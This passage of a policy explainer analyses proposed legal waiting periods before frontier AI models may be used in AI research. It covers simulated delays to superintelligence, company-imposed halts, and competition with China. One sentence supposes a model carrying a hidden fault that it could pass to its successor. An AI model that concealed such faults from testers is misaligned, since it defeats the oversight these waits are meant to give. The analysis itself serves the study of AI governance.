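|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Companies that volunteer | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's commitment | Anthropic | Research on future models, except safety work | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier AI companies | Improving future frontier models | 60 to 90 days, extendable |
| AI Futures Project | Companies doing AI research | Any use in AI research | 9 months |
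| annawang's proposal | Developers of models well above the last approved one | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 |

The European Union's 2025 code of practice includes a guideline, which miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, that at least 20 business days of testing time are appropriate for most evaluation methods.

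### What a developer can do during the wait

Under annawang's proposal, a laboratory can keep its chips and staff busy during the waiting period, because it may continue training a checkpoint it has filed and may train the next one. annawang considered blocking this training too, but expected developers to respond by producing fewer checkpoints for testing. Blocking it would also let better algorithms accumulate unused, which could cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumed.

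The laboratory can also file many checkpoints, each with its own waiting period. If the wait is 60 days and it files one every 30 days, the newest checkpoint its researchers may use is always between 60 and 90 days old. If it files one every five days, the range is 60 to 65 days, and it has to test twelve checkpoints at once instead of two. The extra spending makes the newest usable checkpoint up to 25 days more recent, but no filing schedule can make it less than 60 days old.

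Repairing a model restarts the waiting period, because the new weights have a new hash. If testers find a fault on day 50 and engineers fix it in five days, researchers can't use the repaired model until day 115. The auditor could release a named checkpoint early in an emergency, but only to deal with a specific incident. annawang also mentions starting the waiting period from an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final one. That would avoid the second wait, but someone would have to decide how similar the two must be, and a developer in a hurry would argue for a loose standard.

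annawang's proposal compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so a developer can't escape the rule through a series of improvements each too small to trigger a wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because a model that finds bugs in training code makes the next model both safer and quicker to build.

### How 60 days of waiting become 126

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), published two days after Amodei's essay, simulates his proposal. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The simulation uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which projects how AI progress accelerates as AI systems take over more of the research. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

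The delay is longer than one wait because every new model has to wait. But it is much shorter than all the waits added together, because research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind. If a new model makes research m times as fast as the previous one, then W days of work with the older model achieve what the newer one would have achieved in W/m days. Each wait therefore costs

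days lost = W × (1 − 1/m)

as long as the research outlasts the wait. A hypothetical series of five models shows how the losses add up. The first takes 180 days of research, each later one needs the same amount of work, and each makes research 1.5 times as fast as the model before it. The example ignores the time for training.

| Model | Research time without a wait | With a 60-day wait | Days lost |
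|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 days | 180 days | 0 |
| 2 | 120 days | 140 days | 20 |
| 3 | 80 days | 100 days | 20 |
| 4 | 53 days | 73 days | 20 |
| 5 | 36 days | 53 days | 18 |
| Total | 469 days | 547 days | 78 |

Most waits cause a delay of a third of their length. The last causes slightly less, because the laboratory finishes model 5 about a week before it may use model 4, so the rest of that wait has no effect. Something similar may explain why longer waits caused less delay per day of waiting in the simulation, where the 14-day rule delayed superintelligence by 2.6 days for every day of waiting and the 60-day rule by 2.1.

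The AI Futures Project published its own estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The table compares Lifland's median estimates with Gould and Bostock's results.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
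|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

Later milestones are delayed more because more models must go through a waiting period first. The two sets of figures agree well, but they come from the same group's model, so one doesn't confirm the other. Lifland stresses that his medians summarise very wide ranges. He also calls his assumptions generous, since Amodei's rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

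The most important unknown is m, the factor by which a new model speeds up research compared with the last one. If experiments rather than AI labour limit research, as in Davidson's model of compute bottlenecks, m is close to one and a waiting period causes almost no delay. If each new model can do work that the last one could not do at all, m is large. At m = 10, a 60-day wait would delay research by 54 days.

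Lifland's group also estimated the effect of a single long delay. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and in the simulation this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledges in notes to his essay will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The two accounts measure different things, so the postponed model may well arrive six weeks late even if the research behind it loses only a few days.

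These delays are short compared with what Amodei hopes for. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth in capabilities so that work on risks could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote him as hoping for "an extra year or two". At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, one extra year would require a waiting period of about 174 days, and probably longer, because each added day of waiting seems to add less delay. At the same rate, the nine-month rule would cause a delay of about 19 months, but this estimate is probably too high for the same reason.

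A 60-day waiting period would also give people time to study each model before it helped to build its successor. If a model had a hidden fault that it could pass on, finding it in that time would matter even if the rule barely delayed superintelligence.

### Halts that companies chose

No company has yet had to obey a long waiting period set by law, so the closest cases are halts that companies imposed on themselves. OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026 delayed its biggest training run by a few weeks (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, 2026), and its September halt lasted 11 days.

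Such halts can cost far more per day than a waiting period does, because a wait that blocks only one use of one model leaves the chips free for everything else. A $10 billion set of chips loses nearly $8 million of its value a day, so leaving them idle for 11 days would waste about $85 million.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a rich company waiting. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that pretraining would begin in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security. Anthropic planned to wait that long even with more staff working on safety and security. UA.News reports that it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also addressed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities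 and began training sensitive models on isolated clusters.

In both cases, a company with billions to spend judged that it could not buy enough safety work quickly enough to keep to its schedule. These cases don't establish a minimum time, because both companies could have trained sooner and accepted more risk, and neither has published how much faster the security work would have gone with a larger budget.

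OpenAI reviews a model in two stages, once before employees use it and again before customers do. If each review takes ten days after training ends, the two add 20 days, though testing checkpoints early could save many of them. But when a model falls short, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, the wait has no fixed length.

### A number of days or a standard to meet

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an older proposal, relied entirely on standards. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research, other developers would pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Such a pause applies to the models that seem dangerous, and spending money on fixing the problem can shorten it.

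It is difficult to decide whether a model has met the standard. Lifland thinks contested decisions about blocking models are unavoidable given the present science of risk assessment. The best arguments for a fixed waiting period are that an auditor needs only a hash and a date to enforce it, and that a company under commercial pressure can't shorten it by calling its tests finished.

A company could also obey the rule by doing nothing with the model for 60 days. thezvi worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that legally required tests and audits would have no real force, and a minimum wait alone would not give them any. A minimum wait combined with a standard would be better than either alone. Anthropic's pretraining delay already has that form, since it lasts at least six weeks and ends only when the company is satisfied.

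Competition is the main reason to put the wait in law. As 80,000 Hours points out, each week a company waits gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

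Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that such a law would make the regulator a single point of failure and let established companies write rules that shut out newcomers. His first objection applies mainly to the power to block models or extend waits, which requires judgement, and much less to a fixed waiting period. The second is weaker if a rule covers only frontier models, because few newcomers build them.

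Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower progress could deprive society of new cures and other benefits, but they still want governments to prepare for a slowdown in case automated AI research proves dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzes the same trade-off mathematically from the standpoint of people alive today. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Amodei's plan would instead slow the development of highly capable AI.

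Some critics want far more than 90 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Whether the United States could accept a longer wait depends partly on how quickly Chinese developers would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It argues that delaying American releases would probably preserve the real gap, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from.

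Amodei's waiting period restricts research instead, so American companies could keep releasing models for others to copy. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a 126-day delay would shorten the American lead by about four months. ChinaTalk expects limits on American research to remove a sizeable part of the lead but not all of it, partly because China is short of chips. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary.
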